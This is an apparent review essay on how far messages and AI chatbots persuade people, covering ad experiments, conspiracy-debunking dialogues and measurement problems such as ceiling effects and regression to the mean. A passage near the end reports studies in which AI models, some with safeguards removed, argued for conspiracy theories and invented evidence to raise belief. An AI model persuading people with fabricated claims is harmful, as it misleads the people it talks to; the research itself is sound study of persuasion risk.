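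The ads moved ratings of the targeted candidate in the intended direction by an average of 0.049 points on a 1–5 scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. They changed vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on some audiences. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and independents were not significantly more persuadable than partisans. Ads may have moved candidate ratings more in the general election than in the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates. This is the opposite of what the familiarity explanation predicts, though the difference could be due to chance.

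Democrats were an exception, responding more to ads favoring their own side (0.106 points) than to ads favoring Republicans (−0.026). Republicans responded about equally to both. When the researchers grouped participants by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the effects on candidate ratings differed significantly between groups (p = 0.0002), but the effects on vote intention did not (p = 0.096, as corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*).

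The researchers also estimated how much the true effects varied between experiments, after allowing for sampling noise. The standard deviation was 0.07 points, or about 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale. By that estimate, hardly any ad would move ratings by more than 5 points on that scale.

This variation is small in absolute terms but larger than the average effect. If AI conversations moved people 9 points on average and their effects varied in the same proportion, the standard deviation would be about 13 points. Nobody knows whether variation grows with the average in this way, so the uniformly small effects of ads don't show that larger effects of AI would also be uniform. The ads were also all about presidential candidates, so the experiments compared audiences and messages but not policy issues.

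### When a party leader disagrees

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages to test whether arguments stop working on partisans once they learn where their party stands.

Rand and Tappin describe their experiment in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* In September 2021, they asked more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, for their opinions on five issues each. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither. For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump had endorsed techniques such as waterboarding, and some read that a 2014 Senate report had found that these techniques rarely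 produced reliable information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for waterboarding averages 60 among Trump voters who see neither message, 55 among those who see only the argument and 68 among those who see only Trump's position. If party loyalty made them ignore the argument, those who saw both would also average about 68. If they weighed the two messages separately, those who saw both would average about 63, because the argument would still lower support by 5 points.

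The results looked like the second case. Learning their leader's position moved people toward it, but the argument moved them about as much as it moved people who hadn't seen that position. The pattern held across a wide range of issues and demographic groups. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the main results.

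This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which information linking ChatGPT to the opposing party made it up to 28% less persuasive. But that information gave people a reason to distrust the source of the argument, whereas learning that Trump supports waterboarding gives a Trump voter no particular reason to distrust a paragraph about a Senate report.

Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic fits this distinction. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that partisan endorsers often reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated and that a Trump endorsement polarized them, while nonpartisan information rarely did. Parallel persuasion by an AI is therefore most plausible when people don't think the AI has taken a side.

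The result also has a limit outside experiments, because Tappin, Berinsky and Rand showed people the leader's position without the supporting arguments that usually accompany it in partisan media. A voter who also hears those arguments might end up with their original opinion, even if they respond to every argument they hear.

### Does tailoring help an AI persuade?

Few AI experiments were designed to test whether persuasion works about equally across issues and audiences, but several have tested personalization, or adapting the message to the individual. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, an AI that knew something about each person should have a large advantage.

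Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- They gave the model the participant's first rating and written explanation.
- They trained models on past conversations together with the participants' attitudes, demographics and political views.
- They used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would best persuade that particular person.

When pooled, these methods added 0.43 pp to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 pp. Instructing the AI to use facts and evidence, without giving it information about the person, added about five times as much. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 pp apart.

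Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested customization and conversation on two divisive American issues. One experiment covered immigration (1,862 people) and the other covered teachers' political views in schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
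- a single message tailored to the person's background and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counseling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

The first three methods were about equally persuasive and the motivational interview was often the weakest, though the researchers had expected each method to work better than the one before it. The interview on immigration had no significant effect on attitudes, but otherwise the methods shifted them by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

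The effects were similar on both issues, even though the researchers expected liberals to have more morally charged views on immigration and conservatives to be more vocal about schools. This fits parallel persuasion. But the researchers chose both issues because they were salient and divisive, so the similarity doesn't show that an obscure issue would give the same result.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences between methods only if they were about 1.5 percentage points (pp) or more, so the 0.43 pp gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found would have been too small for them to detect reliably. The gain from conversation may also have been too small. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message from the same model, but if the static message had a 3 pp effect, that gain would be only 1.2 to 1.6 pp. The two studies' results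 may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### Why small gains from tailoring are only indirect evidence

Tailoring pays when different people respond best to different arguments:

*gain from tailoring = average effect when everyone gets their own best argument − average effect of the best single argument*

Skeptics of AI persuasion instead claim that some people move less than others whatever the argument. Two hypothetical populations, each split evenly between two groups, show how much these claims can differ. The numbers are shifts on a 0–100 scale.

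| | Economic argument | Moral argument |
|---|---|---|
| First public: firm opponents | 2 | 1 |
| First public: undecided people | 12 | 8 |
| Second public: business owners | 10 | 4 |
| Second public: churchgoers | 4 | 10 |

In the first public, the economic argument works best on everyone and moves people 7 points on average. Tailoring therefore adds nothing, even though undecided people move six times as far as firm opponents. In the second public, either argument alone moves people 7 points on average. Giving each group the argument that works best on it raises the average to 10, even though the two groups are equally persuadable. The gain from tailoring could therefore be small even when some people are much more resistant to persuasion than others.

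Argyle and colleagues found some signs of this. When they divided participants by their initial views, some groups moved further than others under all four methods, but within each group the methods generally did not differ significantly.

Tailoring can also fail when people do differ in what persuades them. Age, party and a short written explanation may not reveal which argument will work, or the model may use the information badly. An AI without a profile can also adapt during a conversation, because people tell it their objections. When it does, Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments compare more tailoring with less, and the measured gain understates how much people differ in what persuades them.

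### Policies, votes and sample sizes

Most of this evidence concerns policies, but the skeptic worries most about elections. Lin and colleagues found that AI moved Americans' presidential preferences only slightly. The campaign ad experiments did measure vote intention, and the ads had almost no effect on anyone. That result is uniform across audiences, but a skeptic would also expect it if most people's views of presidential candidates are firm.

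Coppock estimates that an op-ed, video ad or summary of research typically shifts policy attitudes by about 5 percentage points, whereas presidential ads moved candidate ratings by 1.2 points. The issue may not fully explain this difference, since a short ad contains less information than an op-ed, but the comparison hardly suggests that effects are the same everywhere. The consistency that Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found across 24 issues concerned whether a leader's position weakened the arguments, so the arguments could still have been much more persuasive on some issues than on others.

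The evidence for equal effects across audiences is stronger, but it often depends on failing to find a difference, and a study with too few participants can easily miss one. Suppose a study assigns equal numbers of people to treatment and control, half of the participants belong to each party, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The table shows how many participants the study needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, without adjusting for initial ratings.

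| What the study is trying to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 5 points | about 800 |
| A 5-point difference between the parties' effects | about 3,100 |
| A 2.5-point difference between the parties' effects | about 12,500 |

The last row would apply if one party moved 6.25 points and the other 3.75. Detecting that 2.5-point difference takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the 5-point average, because each party's estimate uses only half the sample and the difference is half as large as the average.

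Defenders of parallel persuasion can point to dozens of experiments, rather than a single test, in which opposed groups moved in the same direction. Pooling the results makes the estimates more precise. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also estimate how much the effects vary instead of claiming that there are no differences. This is more informative than a nonsignificant test, which may not rule out large differences. For example, among the policy professionals who read the flat-tax op-ed, the effect on Republicans was 0.23 points larger than the effect on Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the two parties may have responded equally or the Democrats may not have responded at all.

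## The case that specific evidence moves even firmly held beliefs

In most persuasion experiments before chatbots, everyone in a treatment group got the same op-ed, ad or graph. But one video of ballot boxes coming out from under a table may be why someone is certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. If that person reads an article on election security that never mentions the video and remains certain, the belief looks immovable, even though nobody has tried to address the reason for it.

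An article can easily miss the reasons a particular reader believes a conspiracy theory. Suppose twenty arguments for the theory are in circulation, a believer relies on four of them, and an article rebuts five. If the overlap is random, the article will answer only one of the believer's four reasons on average. A chatbot can ask the believer for all four reasons and answer each one.

On this view, committed believers resist ordinary messages because they have more reasons for their beliefs than other people do, and more unusual ones. A chatbot that can answer those reasons well should persuade them too. The choice of issue would still affect measured persuasion, but mainly because the AI can offer more specific evidence on some issues than on others.

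### Answering a believer's own reasons

The claim comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Psychologists had often argued that counterevidence would achieve little because conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a sense of control or uniqueness. The three researchers suspected that earlier counterevidence had been too general.

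Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyzed only people who rated their theory at least 50. In the treatment group, the AI was given the person's rating and evidence and argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

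In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both differences are roughly a fifth of participants' starting level of belief. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The first study also checked people's beliefs again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect that Lin and colleagues measured on US presidential preferences faded much more, perhaps because voters kept hearing about Harris and Trump, while few people come across new arguments about the moon landing.

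*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Their corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. It still shows a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The estimates above and in the next table come from the original analysis,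 so the corrected values may differ slightly.

### Firm believers and people who care

| Participants in the 2024 study | Fall in belief compared with control, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Everyone, first study | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
| Everyone, second study | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| People whose theory was about COVID-19 | 11.8 (7.0 to 16.6) |
| People whose theory was about fraud in the 2020 election | 10.6 (5.5 to 15.7) |
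| The 10% who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories in general | 9.1 (2.7 to 15.4) |
| People who rated their theory as most important to their worldview | 5.8 (0.3 to 11.4) |

The AI lowered belief in every group, but the effect shrank significantly as personal importance rose, which partly supports the skeptic. Among people who gave the highest importance rating (the last row), the effect was less than half the average in either study, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

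Unlike importance, initial belief had a U-shaped relationship with the AI's effect, so the effect did not steadily shrink as people became surer that their theory was true. A similar contrast between importance and extremity appeared across Guess and Coppock's experiments. These results suggest that how much a person cares predicts resistance better than how far their rating lies from the middle.

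Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no significant difference in the effect across 12 types of theory. This is only weak evidence that the subject doesn't matter, because most of the groups were small and participants chose their own theories.

Election fraud is the hardest test among these subjects, because it is salient, familiar and partisan. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments on it before the 2024 US election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in 2020. The AI fact-checked each person's own claim, with arguments tailored either to the information in the claim or to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other.

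The strongest deniers moved most, which is the opposite of what the skeptic predicts. However, someone who starts at 95 has more room to fall than someone who starts at 60, and extreme ratings tend to be followed by milder ones even without persuasion (regression to the mean). So the result shows that firm deniers can move, but it is weaker evidence that they are easier to persuade than others.

The simple statement performed weakly, which fits the idea that people need an answer to their own reasons. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) also fits this idea. It found that after a correction, people still believed a false claim about gun control more if it fitted their existing views. This bias was smaller when the researchers told them the fact-checker was 97% accurate, so distrust of the source probably explains part of it.

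### When there is little evidence to offer

Several studies suggest that the evidence itself persuades people. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation and traced the effect to the AI's facts and evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. A meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* found that rebutting specific dates, timelines and numbers works better than encouraging general skepticism.

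If specific evidence is what persuades people, a chatbot should have less effect when little evidence exists. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied two such cases, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within days of each event, they recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory about it. Some talked to an AI that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about something else.

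| | Trump (472 people) | Kirk (1,042 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief compared with an irrelevant conversation | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Fall in belief compared with the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study, as expected under the evidence-based explanation, though the studies also differed in participants and AI models. The AI's advantage over the list of facts was nearly as large as its advantage over an irrelevant conversation, so the list had little effect.

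Two details fit this account less well. Investigators had released more information about Kirk's killer than about Trump's attacker, yet the AI was hardly more persuasive about Kirk. In the Trump conversations, where it had almost no facts about the attacker's motives, the AI relied less on factual argument than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions and recommended credible sources. A chatbot can therefore weaken a belief somewhat by showing how little evidence supports it, without proving it false.

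Republicans believed the theories more strongly than Democrats did, but the effect did not reliably differ by party. People with firmer beliefs changed them somewhat more than others did in the Kirk experiment, and about as much in the Trump experiment.

### People who are undecided about a conspiracy theory

All these experiments tested arguments against a claim that participants believed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 and whose written explanation showed real ambivalence. They then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory.

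| AI model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the AI was allowed to invent evidence, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. In a fourth study, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote the theory and instead lowered belief by 14 points.

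About nine in ten of the theories were false, so specific claims can persuade people whether or not they are true. The 2024 study could not have found this, because its AI argued only against conspiracy theories and a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true.

The researchers chose undecided people so that they could compare the two effects fairly. Had the AI argued against theories with believers and for them with skeptics, any difference between the effects might have come from differences between the people. Undecided people also have similar room to move in either direction. But choosing them meant studying only people without firm views on the theories. The experiments show that an AI can talk an undecided person into a conspiracy theory, but not whether it could do the same to someone who firmly rejects it.

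Studies on the same survey marketplace allow a rough comparison between undecided people and believers. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated their 2024 experiment on Lucid, now called Cint, believers' belief fell by 11.0 points compared with a control group. Undecided people from Lucid moved 12.1 and 12.9 points when the AI argued against their theory without a truthfulness instruction. If conviction were a major obstacle, the undecided should have moved much further than the believers. The comparison is imperfect because the AI models differed, the studies of undecided people had no control group, and believers had further to fall.

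The subject seems to have mattered more here than in the 2024 study. The gap in belief between people whose AI argued for a theory and people whose AI argued against it was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive US air base. All these participants started undecided, so differences in initial belief are unlikely to explain why one gap was about twice the other. Political identification did not reliably predict how far people moved.

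### Arguments against people's most important issues

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, but *Confronting core issues* tested arguments about political positions that participants cared deeply about. Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write the arguments. Participants named the issues themselves, covering 66 topics, with abortion among the most common. In the first experiment, their average certainty about their positions was 97 out of 100.

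| Experiment | Counterarguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single sentences | No change in agreement with their own position; certainty fell slightly in one condition |
| 2 | Single sentences, a week after the initial ratings | No change in agreement; certainty fell slightly |
| 3 | A passionate but civil paragraph | Agreement fell by 0.51 on a seven-point scale; no clear change in certainty |
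| 4 | A hostile paragraph | People became more willing to defend their position and to bear costs for it |
| 5 | A civil or a hostile paragraph | Civil: less willing to defend it. Hostile: more willing to bear costs for it |

The civil paragraph in the third experiment softened attitudes by an amount equivalent to about 8.5 points on a 0–100 scale, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI conversations on assigned political issues. Politically knowledgeable people moved further than others, whereas Lin and colleagues found that people involved in politics moved less. The hostile arguments attacked people as well as positions. One participant who favored free public college read that it was "time to stop expecting handouts".

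These results show that an AI can weaken some firmly held political attitudes, but they only partly test the claim about specific evidence. GPT-3 received each participant's position but not the reasons for it, and it could not reply to objections. A conversation that addressed those reasons might have had a larger effect.

The second experiment also compared strong and weak attitudes within the same people. Participants chose their most important issue and one they followed without having a strong opinion, and read arguments about both. Velez and Liu asked some participants to focus on whether each argument was true. In that group, people who read only counterarguments ended up less certain than people who read only supporting arguments, by 0.52 points on a nine-point scale for the less important issue and 0.17 for the most important one. They asked others to consider what the arguments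 meant to them, given their existing beliefs. In that group, the difference was 0.02 for the less important issue and 0.13 for the most important one. Strong attitudes were thus more resistant than weak ones when people focused on whether the arguments were true and, if anything, slightly less resistant when people considered what the arguments meant to them.

### Facts, values and party loyalty

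The main objection to this view is that its best evidence concerns factual beliefs. Someone can check whether a voting machine switched votes. Evidence cannot settle in the same way whether abortion is wrong, or whether a person should stay loyal to their party. It can change such an attitude only to the extent that the attitude depends on a factual belief:

*change in attitude = change in belief × how much the attitude depends on that belief*

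Suppose an AI convinces three opponents of a rent cap that the cap would harm new construction less than they thought, and each person's belief in the harm falls by 20 points.

| Main reason for opposing the cap | Attitude change per point of belief change | Rise in support for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| It would reduce construction | 0.8 | 16 points |
| Several reasons, including construction | 0.3 | 6 points |
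| Owners have a right to set their own rents | 0 | 0 points |

The evidence convinces all three equally, but the third person's attitude doesn't move because it was never based on construction. This could also explain why the reports in Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment changed supporters' attitudes more than opponents'. For the same reason, a Republican who gives up a claim about voting machines may keep voting Republican because of taxes or abortion. A large effect on beliefs about election fraud is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI could change votes.

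The distinction between facts and values doesn't fully predict which views can change. Claims of election fraud are factual but closely tied to party, and the AI still reduced belief in them. Changing a belief can also affect how people feel about a group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that the conversations also improved opinions of Jews among people who initially viewed them unfavorably. The civil paragraphs in *Confronting core issues* weakened positions that often rest on values.

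The 2024 study and *Dialogues on Democracy* included only people who endorsed a claim, and the AI always argued against it, so neither study can show how people who reject a claim would respond to arguments for it. This screening also gives everyone plenty of room to move in the AI's direction, whereas a study that assigns policy stances at random includes many people who already agree with the AI.

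That difference alone can make an AI look more persuasive on conspiracy theories than on policies. Suppose an AI always moves people a fifth of the way toward the end of the scale it argues for. Believers who start at 80 will fall by 16 points when it argues against their theory. On a policy where ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same AI will move people by an average of 10 points.

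## Do opponents move more, or does the scale make it look so?

The three views differ on how far the AI moves people who already oppose the stance it argues for. Skeptics expect firm opponents to move less than others, while defenders of parallel persuasion expect opponents to move about as far as everyone else. If specific evidence is what persuades people, opponents might move further, because they have objections that the AI can answer.

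In the largest study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations moved people who initially disagreed with the stance the AI argued for by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for participants overall. They also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personalization, using the 500 conversations that an algorithm predicted would work best. That effect was 15.9 points overall. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 points in the 2025 preprint and 26.1 in the published version.

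The 9.4-point average includes the opponents, so the gap between them and the other participants is larger than the gap between them and the average. If 40% of participants disagreed at first, for example, the other 60% moved only about 5.5 points on average.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describes the same pattern in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, where the AI had the most effect on people who opposed its candidate. However, the way people answer rating questions can produce this pattern even when opponents are no easier to persuade.

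### Three artefacts

The simplest artefact is a ceiling effect. Someone who rates a stance at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, so if the AI's arguments would otherwise have added 15, the measured change is 5 points too small. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, when the AI argues against something that people already rate near 0.

Regression to the mean makes people with unusually low or high ratings drift back toward the average. A rating reflects a person's usual view plus some noise, such as their mood or how they read the question that day. When most people's usual views are near 50, those who answer 20 include many who usually answer higher and happened to answer low. Their next rating will probably be higher, even if nobody talks to them. When ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected second rating is:

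*expected second rating = mean + correlation × (first rating − mean)*

The correlation measures how closely people's first and second ratings match, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.8, someone who scores 20 should score 50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26 the next time, and someone who scores 80 should score 74. On a polarized issue, people tend to drift toward the average of their own camp rather than the overall mean, so the size of this artefact depends on the issue.

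People may also use the scale unevenly, so that the same change of mind shifts their ratings by different amounts. Suppose people rate the percentage chance that a rent cap would help tenants, and the AI presents evidence that doubles everyone's odds. A person at 50 moves to 67, a person at 10 moves to 18, and a person at 90 moves to 95. All three responded equally to the evidence, but their ratings rose by 17, 8 and 5 points.

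Coarse scales add to the problem. On a seven-point scale, someone at 6 can only stay there, move down or move up to the maximum, and a modest change of mind may not register. Epstein (2025), in a thesis on survey measurement, argues that any scale with fixed ends leaves unequal room for change, and finds signs that respondents are sensitive to this.

### What a control group removes

Comparing against a randomized control group removes the effect of regression to the mean, because the regression happens equally in both groups. In this example, the mean is 50, the correlation is 0.8 and the AI adds exactly 8 points to everyone's second rating.

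| | People who start at 20 | People who start at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating, control group | 26 | 74 |
| Second rating, treatment group | 34 | 82 |
| Before-and-after change, treatment group | +14 | +2 |
| Treatment group minus control group | 8 | 8 |

The comparison with the control group shows that opponents and supporters are equally persuadable, although the raw changes make opponents seem seven times as persuadable.

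Hackenburg and colleagues had a control group, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the 15.2-point effect they found. It could explain part of the result in the election experiments, which had no neutral control group. Someone who rated their preference at 95 for Trump was more likely to answer a little lower than a little higher the next time, whichever AI they talked to. Presidential preferences are stable, so regression to the mean was probably small, but the measured effects on opponents in the US experiment were also only a few points.

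A control group doesn't remove a ceiling effect. Suppose the AI's arguments would add 15 points to a rating of 90 on a 100-point scale. Treated participants stop at 100 while control participants stay at 90, so the measured effect is 10 points, and adding more control participants wouldn't recover the missing 5. A control group also doesn't correct for uneven use of the scale, since both groups use the same one.

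Asking several questions can reduce the noise that causes regression to the mean. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, asked three, including whether the policy was a bad idea. But repeated questions may make people stick to their first answer. For this reason, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism with 616 participants, used a single question and hid it among others on social media and climate change.

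### How much could a ceiling explain?

A ceiling can't have inflated the 15.2 points, because it only limits how far people can rise. If it contributed to the gap, it did so by shrinking the effect on people who already agreed.

How much it shrinks that effect depends on whether many people move a little or a few move a lot. The table shows three invented AIs arguing for a stance whose initial ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Opponents are people who start below 50.

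| What the AI does | Opponents | Supporters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 points for everyone, up to the ceiling | 15.0 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Adds 60 points for one person in four, up to the ceiling, and nothing for the rest | 14.8 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Moves everyone a fifth of the way to 100 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

With the AI that adds 15 points for everyone, the ceiling affects only people who start above 85, so it explains little of a gap like the one between 15.2 and 9.4. With the AI that adds 60 points for one person in four, the ceiling reduces the measured change for every supporter who is persuaded, and this produces most of such a gap. That AI is just as persuasive with supporters as with opponents, but the scale misses more than half of its effect on supporters.

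The AI that moves everyone a fifth of the way to 100 comes closest to the measured figures, and in that case the gap between opponents and supporters may be more than an artefact of the scale. Supporters may move less because they have already heard and accepted most of the AI's arguments, as in Zaller's model. This would be a real difference in how people respond, but it wouldn't mean that supporters resist persuasion.

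### Correcting for where people start

Researchers have several ways to deal with differences in starting position, and each leaves something out.

The most common method is to adjust for baseline attitude by including the first rating in the regression, as Hackenburg and colleagues do. Suppose that, by chance, the treatment group starts at 45 and the control group at 50, in a population with a mean of 50, and the AI's true effect is 8 points. If the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.8, the treatment group should end at 54 and the control group at 50. Comparing only the final ratings would put the effect at 4 points, while comparing the changes would put it at 9, because the treatment group would have risen by a point without the AI. Baseline adjustment adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the difference in final ratings, which gives the true effect of 8.

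*Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends analyzing final scores with the first score included in the regression, rather than analyzing change scores. Patients with low first scores generally improve more than patients with high ones, so subtracting the first score doesn't correct for a chance imbalance between the groups. Change scores work if the regression also includes the first score. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* uses this combination, which gives the same treatment effect as the recommended method.

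Baseline adjustment estimates one average effect for everyone, so it can't show whether opponents move more, and it doesn't remove the scale's ceiling. Adding an interaction between treatment and first rating lets the effect vary with that rating, but usually only along a straight line, which would miss a pattern like the one in the odds example, where people in the middle moved furthest.

Comparing treated and control participants with the same starting point doesn't require that assumption, but it does require many participants. Splitting 1,000 people into ten equal bands leaves about 50 treated and 50 control participants in each. If their final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 within a band, the 95% confidence interval for each effect extends about 6 points either way. The comparison also doesn't remove the ceiling effect, and noisy first ratings put some people in the wrong band.

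Dividing each group's change by the room it had to move up the scale corrects for the ceiling more directly. If initial ratings in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, opponents would have had 75 points of room on average and participants overall 50. The AI would then have moved opponents by 20% of their room and participants overall by 19%, so nearly all of the difference between them would disappear.

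But dividing each person's shift by their starting distance from the top of the scale treats a rise from 90 to 92 as equal to a rise from 10 to 28, though they may not be equal changes of mind. Near the top, the scores can also be extreme or undefined. Someone who slips from 98 to 90 scores −400%, and someone who starts at 100 has no score. Dividing a group's average shift by its average starting distance from the top avoids these extreme values. Medical researchers face a related problem when they divide a patient's change by the starting score, which a simulation study found to be statistically inefficient (*The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*).

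Counting the opponents who cross the midpoint is easy to interpret but, as with the two publics in the earlier rent example, the count depends heavily on how many people start just below it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which found chatbots and humans about equally persuasive among opponents overall, gives results for opponents on both a rating scale and a yes-or-no measure:

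| Issue | Chatbot's effect on the rating scale | Chatbot's effect on the yes-or-no measure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 0.51 | 10.5 percentage points |
| Tuition for immigrants | 0.55 | 16.9 percentage points |

The chatbot moved ratings by almost the same amount on both issues, but it changed many more yes-or-no answers on tuition. One likely reason is that more opponents on tuition started close to changing sides.

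A count of people who switch sides also needs a control group. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of moral judgments reversed after people watched ChatGPT produce counterarguments. That figure includes any judgments that would have changed anyway when people were asked a second time.

Researchers can also choose an outcome on which people's scores aren't already near the end of the scale. *Confronting core issues* measured people's willingness to defend their position partly for this reason. The drawback is that this willingness isn't the same as agreement with the position.

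### Which side the AI argues

The average effect also depends on how a study decides what the AI argues. Hackenburg and colleagues chose a stance in advance and had the AI argue for it with every participant assigned to that stance. If a participant already agreed, they told the AI to make them agree "EVEN MORE". Argyle and colleagues had the AI always argue against the participant's existing view (counter-attitudinal assignment). *The AI's Poker Face* randomly assigned the AI to argue that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, regardless of what the participant believed.

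Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, 40% of people rate a rent cap at 20 and 60% rate it at 80. An AI moves each person a fifth of the way toward the end of the scale it argues for. Someone at 20 rises by 16 points if the AI argues for the cap and falls by 4 if it argues against it.

| Assignment rule | Shift among people at 20 | Shift among people at 80 | Average shift toward the AI's position |
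|---|---|---|---|
| Always for the cap | 16 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Always against the cap | 4 | 16 | 11.2 |
| Random side | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Always against the participant's view | 16 | 16 | 16.0 |

The same AI looks nearly twice as persuasive under counter-attitudinal assignment as it does when it always argues for the cap. With a fixed stance, the result also depends on baseline support, which is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues chose moderately popular stances for their first ten issues. If the AI moved everyone by 8 points, all four rules would give 8. The choice of rule therefore affects the result only when movement depends on the starting position, whether because of a ceiling or because people really respond differently.

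Argyle and colleagues mostly found effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points when the AI argued against people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned positions by a different rule, so their closest figure is the 15.2-point effect among people who disagreed, rather than the 9.4-point average. Using this figure makes the difference between the studies larger, so something other than the assignment rule must explain it, such as the issues, the AI models or the questions.

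### Opposition, extremity and strength

Opposition means disagreeing with the position the AI argues for, which is different from holding an extreme view or a strong one. A person at 10 and a person at 90 are equally extreme, but only the person at 10 opposes an AI that argues for the stance, and neither rating measures how firmly the person holds the view.

The 15.2-point result among opponents shows that people who disagree with an AI can move substantially toward its position, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement itself blocks persuasion. But it doesn't show that opponents are more persuadable than supporters. Opponents have more than half of the 0–100 scale left to move, so ratings alone can't separate the effect of opposition from the effect of having more room to move.

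*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real UK petitions, which gives a measure of persuasion besides attitude ratings. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people whose prior agreement was 5 out of 7 or lower, but it increased signing mainly among prior supporters, who had rated their agreement above 5. A robustness check suggested that ceiling effects did not cause this split. The analysis was exploratory, but it shows that people whose ratings barely change may still respond to the AI in other ways.

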